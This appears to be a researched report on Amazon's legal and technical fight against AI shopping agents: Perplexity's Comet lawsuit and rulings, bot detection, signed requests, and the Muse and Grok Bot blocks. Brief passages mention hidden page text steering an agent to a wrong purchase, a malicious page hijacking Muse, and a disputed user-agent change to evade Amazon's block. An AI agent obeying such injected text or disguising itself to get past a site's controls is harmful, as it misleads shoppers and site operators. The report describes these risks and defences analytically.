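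The store could instead look for one known agent, as Amazon apparently did with Comet. Such a narrow rule should flag fewer people, but a software update can make it useless. A broader rule that looks for any machine-like behaviour may last longer but cause more false alarms.

The balance also changes as agents become more common. If agents placed 4% of orders, the same detector would stop 38,000 agents and 9,600 people, so about four in five stopped orders would come from agents. Agent traffic is already growing quickly from a small base. *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Cheq, a company that verifies shopping agents, recorded a hundredfold rise over 45 days after the release of Muse and other consumer agents.

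### Signed identification

An agent can spare the store most of this guesswork by identifying itself. With Web Bot Auth, a signature system that Cloudflare promotes, the agent's maker creates a pair of matching keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. The agent signs part of each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature with the public key.

Besides Cloudflare, supporters in 2026 include bot-detection companies such as HUMAN and DataDome. Adoption by agents is less consistent. Wang and colleagues list Comet, OpenAI's Atlas browser and the open-source agents Browser Use and Skyvern among those that may not take part, and note that a participating agent can choose which requests to sign.

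Signing requests is also harder for local agents. If a maker put the same secret key in every copy of its browser, somebody would probably extract it. The maker would instead need to give each copy its own key or sign the requests on its servers, which adds work and could slow the agent down.

A missing signature does not show that a visitor is an agent, because ordinary browsers do not sign their requests this way. A store that wants to admit signed agents and block unsigned ones still has to detect the unsigned ones by their addresses, fingerprints and behaviour, with the same risk of false alarms.

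A valid signature shows only who sent a request. If Meta signed Muse's requests, Amazon could be confident that they came from Muse, but it would still have to decide whether to admit Muse, and on which pages. The signature also would not prove that the shopper had approved a particular order. If hidden text on a product page caused Muse to buy the wrong item, its requests would still have valid signatures.

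## Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity and the March 2026 injunction

Amazon said its technical barrier kept Comet's agent out of customer accounts for less than a day. In November 2025, it sued Perplexity in federal court in San Francisco, relying on the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, and a 2016 decision about Facebook. The judge granted a preliminary injunction in March 2026, but an appeals court suspended it before it took effect.

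### From a request to a lawsuit

Amazon and Perplexity first clashed over Perplexity's earlier shopping feature, Buy with Pro. Amazon contacted Perplexity about it on November 19, 2024. Some of the Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed for the feature had Prime membership, and Kaba wrote that using them this way broke the Prime terms and could make returns difficult for customers. Perplexity agreed to stop.

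Comet shoppers used their own accounts, so the complaint about shared Prime memberships no longer applied. But Perplexity had promised to stay out of Amazon's store until the companies reached a deal, and Kaba describes that promise as covering AI agents in general.

After the contest over the barrier in August 2025, Amazon complained to Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, on September 12 and again on September 29. Three days after the second complaint, Perplexity made Comet free for everyone. Amazon sent a cease-and-desist letter on Friday, October 31, and gave Perplexity until 5 p.m. on Monday to promise to comply. Amazon sued on Tuesday, November 4. It asked for a preliminary injunction the same day, according to The Fashion Law's *Court Blocks Perplexity from Accessing Amazon in Agentic AI Lawsuit*.

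### What Amazon claimed

*Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.*, No. 3:25-cv-09514, is before Judge Maxine Chesney in the Northern District of California. *Amazon sues Perplexity for alleged violations of Computer Fraud & Abuse Act* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2025) quotes a passage in which Amazon compared Perplexity to an intruder who used "code rather than a lockpick".

News reports often reduce the complaint to "computer fraud". IAPP's analysis identifies two claims under the CFAA and one under California law:

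- **CFAA, section 1030(a)(2):** Perplexity intentionally accessed Amazon's computers without authorization, or beyond what Amazon authorized, and obtained information.
- **CFAA, section 1030(a)(4):** Perplexity did so with intent to defraud, by disguising its agent as an ordinary customer, and gained something of value.
- **CDAFA, section 502 of the California Penal Code:** Perplexity knowingly accessed Amazon's computers without permission.

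The March injunction rests on the first and third claims. Amazon does not appear to have claimed breach of contract, although Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reported that Amazon accused Perplexity of violating its terms of service. Amazon used its Conditions of Use as evidence that Perplexity lacked permission. PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026) reported that, according to Perplexity's appeal brief, Amazon later acknowledged that Perplexity was not a party to the Conditions, which would have made a contract claim difficult.

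Amazon sued Perplexity but none of its own customers. Joel Schwarz writes for the IAPP that Amazon had apparently suspended some customers' accounts at first and then reversed course.

Amazon asked for a permanent injunction, damages, the destruction of its data held by Perplexity, and a list of every Amazon account that Perplexity had accessed through Comet. PPC Land reported that Amazon put its losses at "well in excess of $260,000". That is a small sum for Amazon, so the injunction was probably its main goal.

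### The elements of a CFAA claim

To win under section 1030(a)(2), Amazon has to prove five things. Perplexity disputes all of them.

| Element | Amazon's evidence | Perplexity's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional access to a computer | The Comet Assistant opens and uses customers' password-protected accounts | The customer's browser contacts Amazon, and Perplexity's servers never do |
| No authorization, or access beyond it | Amazon objected in August and September 2025, put up a barrier and sent the October letter | Account holders authorized the Assistant to use their own accounts |
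| Information obtained | Private account information reaches Perplexity's servers | Perplexity receives only what the customer can see, and receives it from the customer's computer |
| A protected computer, meaning one used in interstate commerce | Amazon's servers run a national store | Perplexity obtains nothing from those servers |
| Loss of at least $5,000 within a year | Employees spent many hours detecting and blocking Comet | Only technological harm counts, such as corrupted files, and Amazon showed none |

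Amazon's servers are used in interstate commerce, so Perplexity's answer on the fourth element repeats its argument about access. The two sides largely agreed on the facts about access. Amazon's expert conceded that there were "no direct requests from Perplexity hosts to Amazon.com", according to PPC Land. Amazon therefore needed the court to accept that a company can access a website by directing a browser on someone else's computer.

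In a response quoted in MediaPost's *Perplexity Battles Amazon Over Shopping Agent Ban*, Perplexity argued that when somebody visits Amazon in Safari, nobody thinks that Apple, which makes Safari, has accessed Amazon. The comparison works well for Comet as a browser but less well for the Assistant, because Perplexity's servers choose the Assistant's next click, whereas Safari users choose their own.

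The CFAA's $5,000 loss threshold is low, but failing to meet it can defeat a claim. According to IAPP, a court set aside Ryanair's CFAA jury verdict against Booking.com because the airline had not met the threshold. Amazon could easily meet it if its employees' time counted. Perplexity argued that this time did not count, citing *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision that linked loss under the CFAA to technological harm.

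### Facebook v. Power Ventures

Amazon had a strong precedent on authorization in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision by the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind Judge Chesney's court.

Power Ventures ran a website that collected a person's updates from several social networks on one page. The court's opinion in *Facebook Inc v Power Ventures Inc* (Graber, 2016) describes how Power used Facebook users' data, with their permission, in a campaign of emails and other messages promoting its site. Facebook sent Power a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its IP address, but Power continued the campaign.

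The judges found that users' permission was enough for Power to avoid liability before the letter. The letter then overrode that permission, as JD Supra explains, and Power violated the CFAA by continuing. According to a summary published with the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Facebook, Inc. v. Steven Vachani* (2016), "technological gamesmanship" does not excuse a company whose permission has ended, and breaking a website's terms of use is not enough by itself to violate the CFAA. Amazon therefore needed to show that it had refused Perplexity directly.

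The decision also helped Amazon on the loss requirement. Facebook met it with the hours an employee spent analysing and responding to Power's actions, according to Fenwick's *Accessing a Website After Receiving a Cease and Desist Letter*.

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity followed much the same course as *Power Ventures*. Customers gave permission, Amazon objected and put up a barrier, and Perplexity carried on. Kaba cited the case in the October letter, before Amazon sued. McCarthy, who criticizes the precedent, concedes in *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service* (2026) that a login combined with a cease-and-desist letter has "almost always been a CFAA violation".

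McCarthy still considers the comparison imperfect. Power imported Facebook users' information into a competing service and used their networks to advertise itself, while a Comet user is still shopping on Amazon and only delegates some of the work. Perplexity's lawyers added that Power had reached other people's private information without their consent, whereas the Assistant sees only the account of the customer who switched it on. Comet looks less harmful than Power's campaign, but the 2016 rule depends on whether the website has withdrawn permission, so a district judge could reasonably think these differences did not matter.

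Schwarz makes a different argument in IAPP, based on the letters. Facebook's letter ended Power's permission completely, but Amazon's told Perplexity to stop disguising Comet and identify its agents. In his view, this left Perplexity free to continue if it followed Amazon's rules, so the dispute was about breaking those rules. That kind of claim is difficult after *Van Buren*, in which the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database for money had not violated the CFAA, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was improper.

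The October letter partly supports Schwarz, since Kaba denied authorization specifically to "disguised or obscured" agents. But Kaba also demanded that Perplexity respect whatever Amazon decided about agents in its store. According to the complaint, Amazon had told Perplexity in August that it could not deploy Comet's agent there at all. If Amazon can prove it said this, its refusal looks much more like Facebook's.

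The EFF and its allies, including Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, argued that for most of Amazon's pages the court should follow the *hiQ* decision on public data rather than *Power Ventures*. Anyone can view a product page without an account, and McSherry and colleagues wrote that a public page does not become password-protected just because the visitor is logged in. This argument covers an agent that searches and compares products, but not one that opens a customer's past orders or checks out through the account, which is what Amazon mainly complained about.

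### Perplexity's defence

Perplexity responded on the day of the lawsuit with a blog post titled "Bullying is Not Innovation", in which it called Amazon's demand "a threat to all internet users" (Digital Commerce 360, 2025).

Perplexity mainly argued that the Assistant acts only for the customer. The customer has to switch it on, log in to Amazon in the normal way and give further approval for a purchase. Perplexity argued that since customers may do this shopping themselves, they may also let software do it for them. Kaba had accused Perplexity of deploying agents "to log into user accounts", but Perplexity said in its brief that the Assistant cannot log in by itself. It can use an account once the customer has logged in.

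Perplexity also said that login details stay on the customer's device and never reach its servers. Kaba had read Perplexity's terms of use and privacy notice as giving the company broad rights to collect passwords and payment details. Such rights do not show that Perplexity collected any passwords, and McSherry and colleagues, citing the court record, wrote that it did not.

This defence leaves out the other private information in an account. If the Assistant sends Perplexity a screenshot of an order page, the image could show the customer's address or past purchases. Perplexity says it uses screenshots only to complete the task and fix software errors, and deletes them automatically within 30 days. Judge Chesney's order relied on the transfer of account information, which would be a problem for Perplexity even if every password stayed on the customer's device.

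Perplexity's third answer was that Amazon wanted to protect its advertising. Courthouse News' *Amazon wins block against AI-powered shopping assistant* quotes its lawyers as writing that AI agents "don't have eyeballs" for ads, and they argued that Amazon cannot persuade agents to buy extra products. Even if this is true, it is no defence to the CFAA claim, because none of the five elements concerns the website owner's motive. It was more relevant to the injunction, because courts normally grant injunctions to prevent harm that money cannot repair, and money could compensate Amazon for lost advertising sales.

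### The order of March 9, 2026

Judge Chesney heard the parties on Friday, March 6, and ruled the following Monday. Perplexity's appeal brief quotes her as saying at the hearing that people "ought to be allowed" to bring in shopping assistants like this. But she found the CFAA very broad and said she was "kind of stuck" with it. No court had applied *Power Ventures* to AI agents before, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*.

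PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026) sets out the judge's reasoning on each of the four factors considered for a preliminary injunction.

**Likelihood of success.** Judge Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity entered password-protected accounts with the customer's permission but without Amazon's, and sent private information to its own servers. Following *Power Ventures*, she held that the customer's permission was not enough once Amazon had expressly withdrawn its own. She also found that Amazon had spent "significantly more than $5,000" on employees' work to detect and block Comet. She acknowledged that such costs might not count under *Van Buren*, but decided the question in Amazon's favour. McCarthy objects that she did not explain why, but he considers the California claim easier for Amazon because courts there have long counted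 the cost of investigating unauthorized access.

On irreparable harm, Judge Chesney followed earlier decisions in the same district that had treated continued access after a cease-and-desist letter as irreparable harm. Perplexity had made clear that it would continue unless a court stopped it. On appeal, Perplexity objected that this approach made irreparable harm follow automatically from likelihood of success, and that Amazon had produced no evidence of any customer complaining about the Assistant. The objection has some force, because Amazon had already put a dollar figure on at least part of its losses, and harm that money can compensate is generally not irreparable.

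**Balance of hardships.** Perplexity said it would lose users, market share, its early lead in AI shopping and its multimillion-dollar investment in Comet under an injunction. The judge answered that Comet could still go everywhere on the web except Amazon's password-protected accounts. She also gave little weight to harm from having to stop illegal conduct.

Perplexity argued that an injunction would harm the public by reducing consumer choice and innovation. Judge Chesney decided that the public's interest in protecting computers from unauthorized access was enough to support Amazon's request.

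Her reasoning on the last three factors depends heavily on the first, so a mistake about the CFAA would undermine most of the order. If Perplexity's conduct was lawful, there was no unauthorized access to protect the public from, and Perplexity's business losses deserved more weight.

### What the order required

Judge Chesney barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's protected computer systems, or giving others the means to do so. Perplexity also could not create, use or take over Amazon accounts for that purpose. She defined AI agents as software deployed through Comet that can act "autonomously or semi-autonomously" on third-party websites for a user. Customers could therefore have kept shopping on Amazon in Comet with the Assistant switched off. The definition did not cover other companies' agents, so Amazon would have needed a separate order against Meta or xAI.

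Perplexity also had to destroy every copy of Amazon customer data it had obtained through the disputed access, including those held by its web hosts and other service providers. It had to inform its staff of the order and certify that it had complied. Destroyed data is hard to recover after a successful appeal, but if Perplexity really deletes screenshots within 30 days, it may have had little to destroy.

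Perplexity asked the judge to make Amazon post a $1 billion bond, a figure based on Perplexity's market valuation. The bond would compensate Perplexity if the injunction later proved wrong. Judge Chesney required no bond. She reasoned that the order did not threaten Perplexity's entire value, and that she had too little information to estimate what the company would lose from Amazon accounts alone.

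### The stay

Judge Chesney refused to suspend the order for the whole appeal, but she delayed it for seven days so that Perplexity could ask the Ninth Circuit for that longer suspension. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026) overlooked this delay when it reported on March 10 that Perplexity "must for now stop" using Comet to shop on Amazon.

Perplexity appealed on March 10. A week later, Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit had paused the order while it considered the appeal. The pause came on the day the order was due to take effect, so Perplexity never had to remove the Assistant from Amazon or destroy any data under the order. The lack of a bond also mattered less, because Perplexity had no period of enforcement to be compensated for.

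### Criticism of the ruling

McCarthy called the order "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to agentic AI. He complained that Judge Chesney did not consider whether an agent is more like a browser or like a human assistant who has borrowed the customer's login. She also did not discuss whether the law of agency, which governs how one person acts for another, should matter, or whether carrying out a customer's instructions differs from scraping data. He acknowledged that she may have discussed some of this at the hearing.

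Part of his complaint is really about *Power Ventures*, which he thinks gives websites too much control over their users' software. Judge Chesney could distinguish that decision but could not overrule it, and her remarks at the hearing suggest she shared some of his discomfort.

The criticism from McSherry and colleagues is more damaging because it concerns how Comet works. They argued that only the customer's browser communicates with Amazon, and that the order appeared to rest on a "fundamental misunderstanding" of the product. Judge Chesney found that Perplexity accessed accounts "through its Comet browser", but published descriptions of her order include no explanation of why the browser's connection counted as Perplexity's own. *Power Ventures* could not supply one, because that case was about authorization and took access for granted. The Ninth Circuit pointed this out when it lifted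 the injunction in August, according to Ropes & Gray.

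## Why the appeals court lifted the injunction

On August 4, 2026, three Ninth Circuit judges vacated the injunction because they thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity itself had accessed Amazon's computers. The Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to consider how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

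The judges sent the case (No. 26-1444 on appeal) back to Judge Chesney instead of dismissing it. They predicted how Amazon's claims would fare on the evidence so far, and a trial could still turn out differently.

### The facts and the arguments about access

Judge Milan Smith wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Eric Tung and John Hinderaker, a visiting district judge from Arizona. The opinion rests on how Comet works. The browser runs on the user's own machine and exchanges screenshots and instructions with Perplexity's servers, which get only the parts of Amazon's pages that the browser sends them. The judges took much of this account from the brief by McSherry and colleagues, which they thought described the system "most clearly".

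Perplexity argued, citing *Van Buren*, that accessing a computer means entering the system itself, and that its servers never entered Amazon's. It again compared Comet to Safari, which can also fill in a customer's address and payment details at checkout. It also argued that software has no intent, so any intent behind a click belongs to the user.

Amazon answered that Perplexity's servers direct the Assistant, so its actions should count as Perplexity's. Safari passively displays pages, but Perplexity had said the Assistant behaves "like an efficient human shopper".

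The judges heard both sides in Seattle on June 11 and sounded uncertain. According to a news report carried by Stockopedia, Judge Tung suggested that perhaps "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. He added that much of the case "turns on the proper analogy". Judge Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent. If the judges had adopted the key analogy, Amazon would probably have won on access.

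### The user as the one who accesses Amazon

The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization. The judges read "whoever" as a person, which in law includes a company. They considered the Assistant, "however advanced", to be "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it cannot break the law itself. They therefore did not need to answer Judge Hinderaker's question, and the "thorny questions of AI 'intent'", as the EFF put it, were irrelevant.

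This first step does not clear Perplexity, because a company can use a tool to enter someone else's computer. The judges therefore considered whether Perplexity uses the Assistant to enter Amazon's computers, and concluded that the user enters them, with the Assistant's help. Perplexity may receive screenshots and send instructions, but those activities "by themselves" do not amount to entry.

Even if the Assistant is not a person, the court still has to decide who used it to access Amazon. That second step matters more than the Assistant's status, which McCarthy treats as the main issue. The judges acknowledged that the Assistant relies on both the user's direction and instructions from Perplexity's servers, but they said little about why the user, and not Perplexity, is the one who accesses Amazon. The path of the requests seems to have decided the question, and Ropes & Gray reads the lack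 of direct contact between the two companies' servers as decisive.

The judges also drew support from the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour. The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, and its words mean the same thing in a private lawsuit, so Perplexity benefited from the rule. The judges considered Amazon's reading, even if reasonable, a "novel interpretation far afield" from the law's purpose of preventing hacking.

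The judges also worried that if Perplexity was breaking into Amazon's computers, a customer who switched on the Assistant might be guilty of conspiracy or of aiding and abetting. They doubted that Congress wanted this.

But the judges' own conclusion that the user is the one who accesses Amazon creates a similar problem. Since Amazon has forbidden unidentified agents, users might be accused of breaking the law directly. Eric Goldman, in his comments on McCarthy's post, asks whether Amazon could bring such claims under the CFAA and the California law. Customers would have a good defence, because they have valid accounts and the judges thought it unlikely that Congress meant to criminalize people for using the Assistant on Amazon. But the judges did not decide whether those customers have Amazon's authorization.

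### Power Ventures and BrandTotal

Judge Chesney had followed *Power Ventures*, in which Facebook's letter overrode its users' permission. Judge Smith wrote that *Power Ventures* differed from Amazon's case "in several respects", but he explained only one difference. The judges in 2016 had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers and had discussed only whether that access was authorized.

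This meant the judges didn't have to follow the precedent, since courts are generally not bound by a point an earlier court merely assumed. But that reasoning doesn't explain how Power's access differed from Perplexity's. Cooley draws a clearer distinction, which is that Power's own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine.

*Power Ventures* is still binding where a company accesses a website itself. McCarthy, a long-standing critic of the decision, noted that the judges had not overruled it, as some had hoped they would, but he thought they had replaced a bad precedent on agents with a better one.

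Perplexity preferred *Meta Platforms v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 decision by a federal district court in California. BrandTotal distributed a browser extension called UpVoice 2021, which recorded the data people received while using Facebook normally and sent it to BrandTotal. The court held that this was not access to Meta's computers, because the extension collected only what Meta had already sent to the user. The court also relied on the rule of lenity.

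Amazon objected that the Assistant moves around the site instead of just watching, and the judges agreed that it "appears to do more than passive data collection". *BrandTotal* therefore helps explain why Perplexity can receive a screenshot of an Amazon page without accessing Amazon, but it doesn't address who is responsible when the Assistant clicks a button and makes the browser request another page.

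### The California claim

The CDAFA, a California law, forbids accessing a computer without permission or causing somebody else's computer "to be accessed". It defines access to include causing input to a computer or causing it to process data. Amazon argued that this was broader than the CFAA, and that the CDAFA had simpler rules on permission and did not require the defendant to obtain any information.

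The judges acknowledged that Amazon might be right about the definition. But they held that the two claims "rise and fall together", because the California law also applies to the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, and that person was the user.

This is probably the weakest part of the opinion. The user helps cause the input that reaches Amazon by asking for the product, but Perplexity's servers also help cause it when they send the Assistant the command to click "add to basket". The judges gave the California claim only two paragraphs and did not consider whether the user and Perplexity might both be responsible.

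### The other injunction factors

Judge Chesney had found that all four factors favoured Amazon. Judge Smith rejected the suggestion that she had ignored the last three, since she had discussed each one. He did not decide whether a company that shows it is likely to win has also shown irreparable harm. Amazon was not likely to win, so it needed separate evidence of that harm.

Amazon's evidence of lost goodwill concerned a worse shopping experience. The judges contrasted this with an earlier case in which US customs had detained goods that a company had already promised to new customers with large orders. Those customers would plainly not get what they had ordered. It was much less clear how far Amazon's customers would blame the Assistant for a poor choice, since they had chosen to use it.

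The judges also found Amazon's evidence on security too limited, though they accepted that its expert's statement gave some support to its concern. Only one of the risks in the statement involved a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon. According to Perplexity, the expert could not fully reproduce the risks that other researchers had reported, and Perplexity had since dealt with them.

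As in Judge Chesney's order, the last two factors followed from the first, but this time they favored Perplexity. If the Assistant was probably legal, an injunction would burden Perplexity for no good reason. It would also "impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

### What the judges left undecided

The decision settles rather little, because the judges stopped once they had decided who accesses Amazon. They did not decide whether Amazon's objections had ended Perplexity's authorization, or whether the hours Amazon's employees spent blocking Comet count as a loss under the CFAA. *Who's Really at the Keyboard* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) still calls the decision "an early and influential guidepost" for retailers.

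Amazon's second CFAA claim, about intent to defraud, also remains open. Judge Chesney's order did not address it, and Amazon did not argue it on appeal. The claim concerns disguise, and the companies still dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the Assistant's user-agent string after Amazon blocked it. But Amazon would also have to prove access under that section of the law, so it would face the same difficulty.

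The judges limited their ruling to "access" under these two laws and to the technology described in the court filings. They said they were not deciding whether Perplexity could be liable in other contexts, such as tort, the law of civil wrongs. A footnote preserves Amazon's ability to regulate access to its store through "private terms of service for its users".

The appeals court also did not order Amazon to admit the Assistant. Perplexity had asked it only to lift the injunction. Amazon could therefore still try to detect and block Comet by technical means.

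### The outside briefs and the response

The judges received seven outside briefs from 13 organizations. The EFF's brief, written with Mozilla, the AI research group EleutherAI and two other organizations, had the most visible influence, because the judges adopted its technical description.

The ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, also supported Perplexity. According to the institute, journalists and researchers study online platforms with scrapers, browser extensions and AI tools, and often rely on volunteers who share access to their own accounts. If a platform's refusal could override the volunteers' permission, this research might be illegal.

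The ruling only partly protects such work. An extension in a volunteer's browser resembles Comet, but a program that signs in to the volunteer's account from a university's server contacts the platform directly, so *Power Ventures* might still apply to it.

Trade associations for retailers, airlines, software companies and publishers also filed briefs. They included the News/Media Alliance, whose members publish news and share Amazon's interest in controlling which programs use their websites. The court listed these briefs in its opinion but did not discuss their arguments.

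A week after the June hearing, Orin Kerr, a law professor who specializes in computer crime, called the lawsuit "an important case to follow" in *AI Agents and the CFAA* (2026), while noting that it was only at the preliminary injunction stage. McCarthy welcomed the ruling in August but warned that Perplexity "might not be out of the woods just yet" because other legal claims remained.

Goldman was more doubtful about the reasoning. He expects courts to look closely at how much a maker does for its users, and to hold the maker responsible once it crosses an "undefined and currently invisible line". He predicts inconsistent rulings and high legal costs.

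### When the maker does more of the work

Goldman compares the ruling with two older cases. In *Cablevision*, a company offered a video recorder as an online service, and the court held that customers made the copies because they pressed the button. In *Ticketmaster v. RMG*, from 2007, Ticketmaster won against RMG, whose software ticket brokers used to buy scarce tickets. Goldman calls the facts murky, but as he understands them, RMG also relayed the brokers' requests through network addresses associated with it, which made the requests harder to block.

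The relaying put RMG's network in contact with Ticketmaster, which may be enough to reconcile *RMG* with the Perplexity ruling. *Cablevision* is harder to reconcile with it. Although it was a copyright case, it suggests that a machine in a company's data centre can act for the customer who gives the command. A court that followed *Cablevision* might excuse an agent's maker even when the maker's servers contact the store.

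The judges mentioned two facts that could change the result, direct contact and greater control by the maker. Four designs show how these might combine:

| Design | Who contacts the store | Who chooses the steps | Who probably accesses the store |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI model that runs entirely on the user's computer | The user's browser | Software on the user's computer | The user |
| Comet, as the judges understood it | The user's browser | Perplexity's servers, at the user's request | The user |
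| A browser that shops without any request from the user | The user's browser | The maker's servers | Possibly the maker |
| A browser on the maker's servers | The maker's servers | The maker's servers, at the user's request | Unsettled, with more risk for the maker |

The third design shows why direct contact can't be the whole test. A criminal can infect a stranger's computer and use it to break into a bank. The criminal's own server never contacts the bank, yet nobody would say the computer's unsuspecting owner broke in. So the user's decision to send the agent to the store must also matter.

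The customer's decision can be quite remote from the purchase. Suppose a customer tells a local agent to keep the house supplied with water filters. Four months later, the agent visits Amazon, picks a brand and orders three. The customer asked for filters and the requests come from the customer's browser, but the agent maker's servers chose the day, the product and the quantity. The judges gave no test for when the maker has too much control. A maker that asks for approval before each order would have a stronger argument that the customer is still in charge.

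Focusing too much on the path of the requests could also have odd results. An agent's maker could run both the AI model and the browser on its own servers, then route the traffic through the customer's home computer just before it reached the store. The shopper and the store would notice little difference from an ordinary cloud-hosted agent, but the maker could claim that its servers never contacted the store directly. A court would probably do better to ask who controls the browser than which machine sends the last message.

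### The refusal to rehear the case and the amended complaint

On August 18, Amazon asked for a rehearing en banc, by a larger group of the court's judges. It called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review Of Agentic AI Injunction* (2026) reported that Amazon also argued that the three judges had applied the wrong standard of review, and that their ruling should not "occupy the field" when so few courts had considered the subject.

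Appeals judges normally defer to a trial judge's decision on an injunction unless it rests on a legal mistake or a conclusion the evidence cannot support. The three judges stated this standard and then found a mistake about access. Amazon's objection is stronger if who controls the Assistant is a question of fact, because trial judges are owed more deference on facts. But Judge Chesney's short order gave little reasoning about access to which the appeals judges could defer.

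MediaPost reported that the court refused the rehearing on September 10. The August ruling still binds federal trial courts in the nine western states the Ninth Circuit covers, including California and Amazon's home state of Washington.

Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21, apparently the latest public step in the case. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, and that Amazon now relies more on contract law than on hacking law.

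The accusation could still matter for the CFAA claim. In August, the judges relied mainly on the companies' own descriptions of the system, which they said showed no direct contact between Perplexity's servers and Amazon's. They left room for a different result on different evidence. If Amazon can show that the servers did contact its store for Comet's users, it will remove the main reason for the ruling. The experiment by Wang and colleagues was not run on Amazon's website, but it suggests that such contact is technically possible.

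## The blocks on Meta's Muse and xAI's Grok Bot

Amazon could block an agent from its website without a court order, although it had needed one to exclude Perplexity. It blocked Meta's Muse on September 20, 2026, and in mid-October users of xAI's Grok Bot reported that it had been blocked too.

### How Muse works

According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), each Muse runs in the cloud on its own virtual machine, which is software that behaves like a separate computer. This machine, called Muse Secure VM, contains the agent, a web browser and the user's data, and other people's agents cannot reach it. If a malicious web page took control of one person's Muse, this separation should protect other users. It would do less to protect that person, whose stored logins are on the same machine.

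The user describes a task in the Muse app or in WhatsApp, and an AI model called Muse Spark works out the steps. Kitson reported that Muse can connect directly to some services, including Gmail, Ticketmaster and Shopify. On other websites, it opens pages and fills in forms in its own browser, which the user can watch, according to Axios. Muse had no agreed connection to Amazon, so it shopped there through the browser.

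Meta keeps Muse separate at the system level from Sentinel, the agent that supervises it. Before anything leaves the machine, Sentinel checks whether an existing policy allows it, according to SiliconANGLE, and it can also ask the user for permission. If a user has let Muse read email but not send it, Muse can fetch new messages without interrupting the user, but Sentinel should hold back a reply until the user agrees.

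A separate supervisor is useful because a web page that misleads Muse may not mislead Sentinel. But Sentinel checks an action against the permissions it has. If the user asks for a water filter and Muse picks one that doesn't fit, the order may look legitimate. Meta also describes these permissions as the user's choice and gives the store no part in them.

Meta keeps passwords in secure storage, where Muse can use them without its AI model seeing them. This applies whether a user shares a login with Muse or types the password into Muse's browser. A web page therefore can't trick the model into revealing a password. The storage protects the account less well, because once a store has accepted the login, Muse can open the customer's past orders or saved addresses without the password.

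Muse asks for approval before purchases and other sensitive actions, such as sending an email. It also shows the user a record of everything it has done and plans to do. Meta's launch post does not describe what an approval request contains. A shopper could catch a mistake much more easily if the request listed the seller, total price and delivery date than if it only asked whether to buy the item. People may also stop reading the requests if they get too many.

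If Muse pays through Link, Stripe's wallet, Link's purchase protections cover lost or damaged items, price drops and returns on eligible purchases. Meta says Muse is the first AI agent to come with these protections. Muse may have other ways to pay. PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp* reported that an independent inspection of Muse's client code, which runs on the user's device, found three separate checkout paths. If Muse paid with a card saved in the customer's Amazon account, Link's single-use card number would add no protection.

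Meta promises not to share users' conversations, or the data on their virtual machines, with its advertising systems. But users have to opt out if they don't want Meta to train AI models on their interactions with Muse. Meta doesn't say in the post whether those interactions include the web pages that Muse opens, such as a list of past Amazon orders.

When Muse launched, Meta could in theory read the data on a user's virtual machine, according to Deutscher. A planned version, Muse Confidential VM, is meant to prevent this by encrypting the whole machine with a key that only the user holds. WIRED reported that users would manage their keys on their own devices and the machine would run in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that hides its contents even from the server's operator. The project is part of Meta's work with Moxie Marlinspike, who created the encrypted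 messaging app Signal.

Meta also planned to let selected security firms regularly audit Confidential VM's source code, and to publish the finished program files. It promised the new version for later in 2026 and was testing it with a limited number of users in late September.

### From launch to block in twelve days

Meta launched Muse in the United States on September 8. Deutscher reported that people downloaded it more than 730,000 times within five days, and that by September 18 it had passed ChatGPT to become the most popular free app in the App Store. Unlike Comet at its launch, Muse had a free tier, which Meta expected to be enough for the vast majority of users. Amazon could therefore expect far more of these agents in its store.

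Bishop reported that Amazon asked Meta to remove the store from Muse entirely, but the date of the request is not public. Meta refused, according to Kitson and to MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026). These reports appear to be based on Amazon's account, and Meta does not seem to have explained its refusal publicly. Everything Muse sends to the internet must pass through Sentinel, so Meta could presumably have blocked every Muse from Amazon with one rule, and the obstacle was probably not technical.

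Late on Sunday, September 20, Amazon began showing a notice to people who tried to use Muse in its store. In it, Amazon calls "continued access by an unauthorised AI agent" a violation of its terms of use and adds that its customers have agreed to those terms. The words Kitson quotes include no threat against the customer's account, although the Conditions of Use let Amazon close it.

Amazon blocked Muse 12 days after its launch, whereas in 2025 it took 41 days after Comet's release to put up a technical barrier. Its experience with Comet may have helped, and requests from a data centre are easier to recognize than requests from a customer's home.

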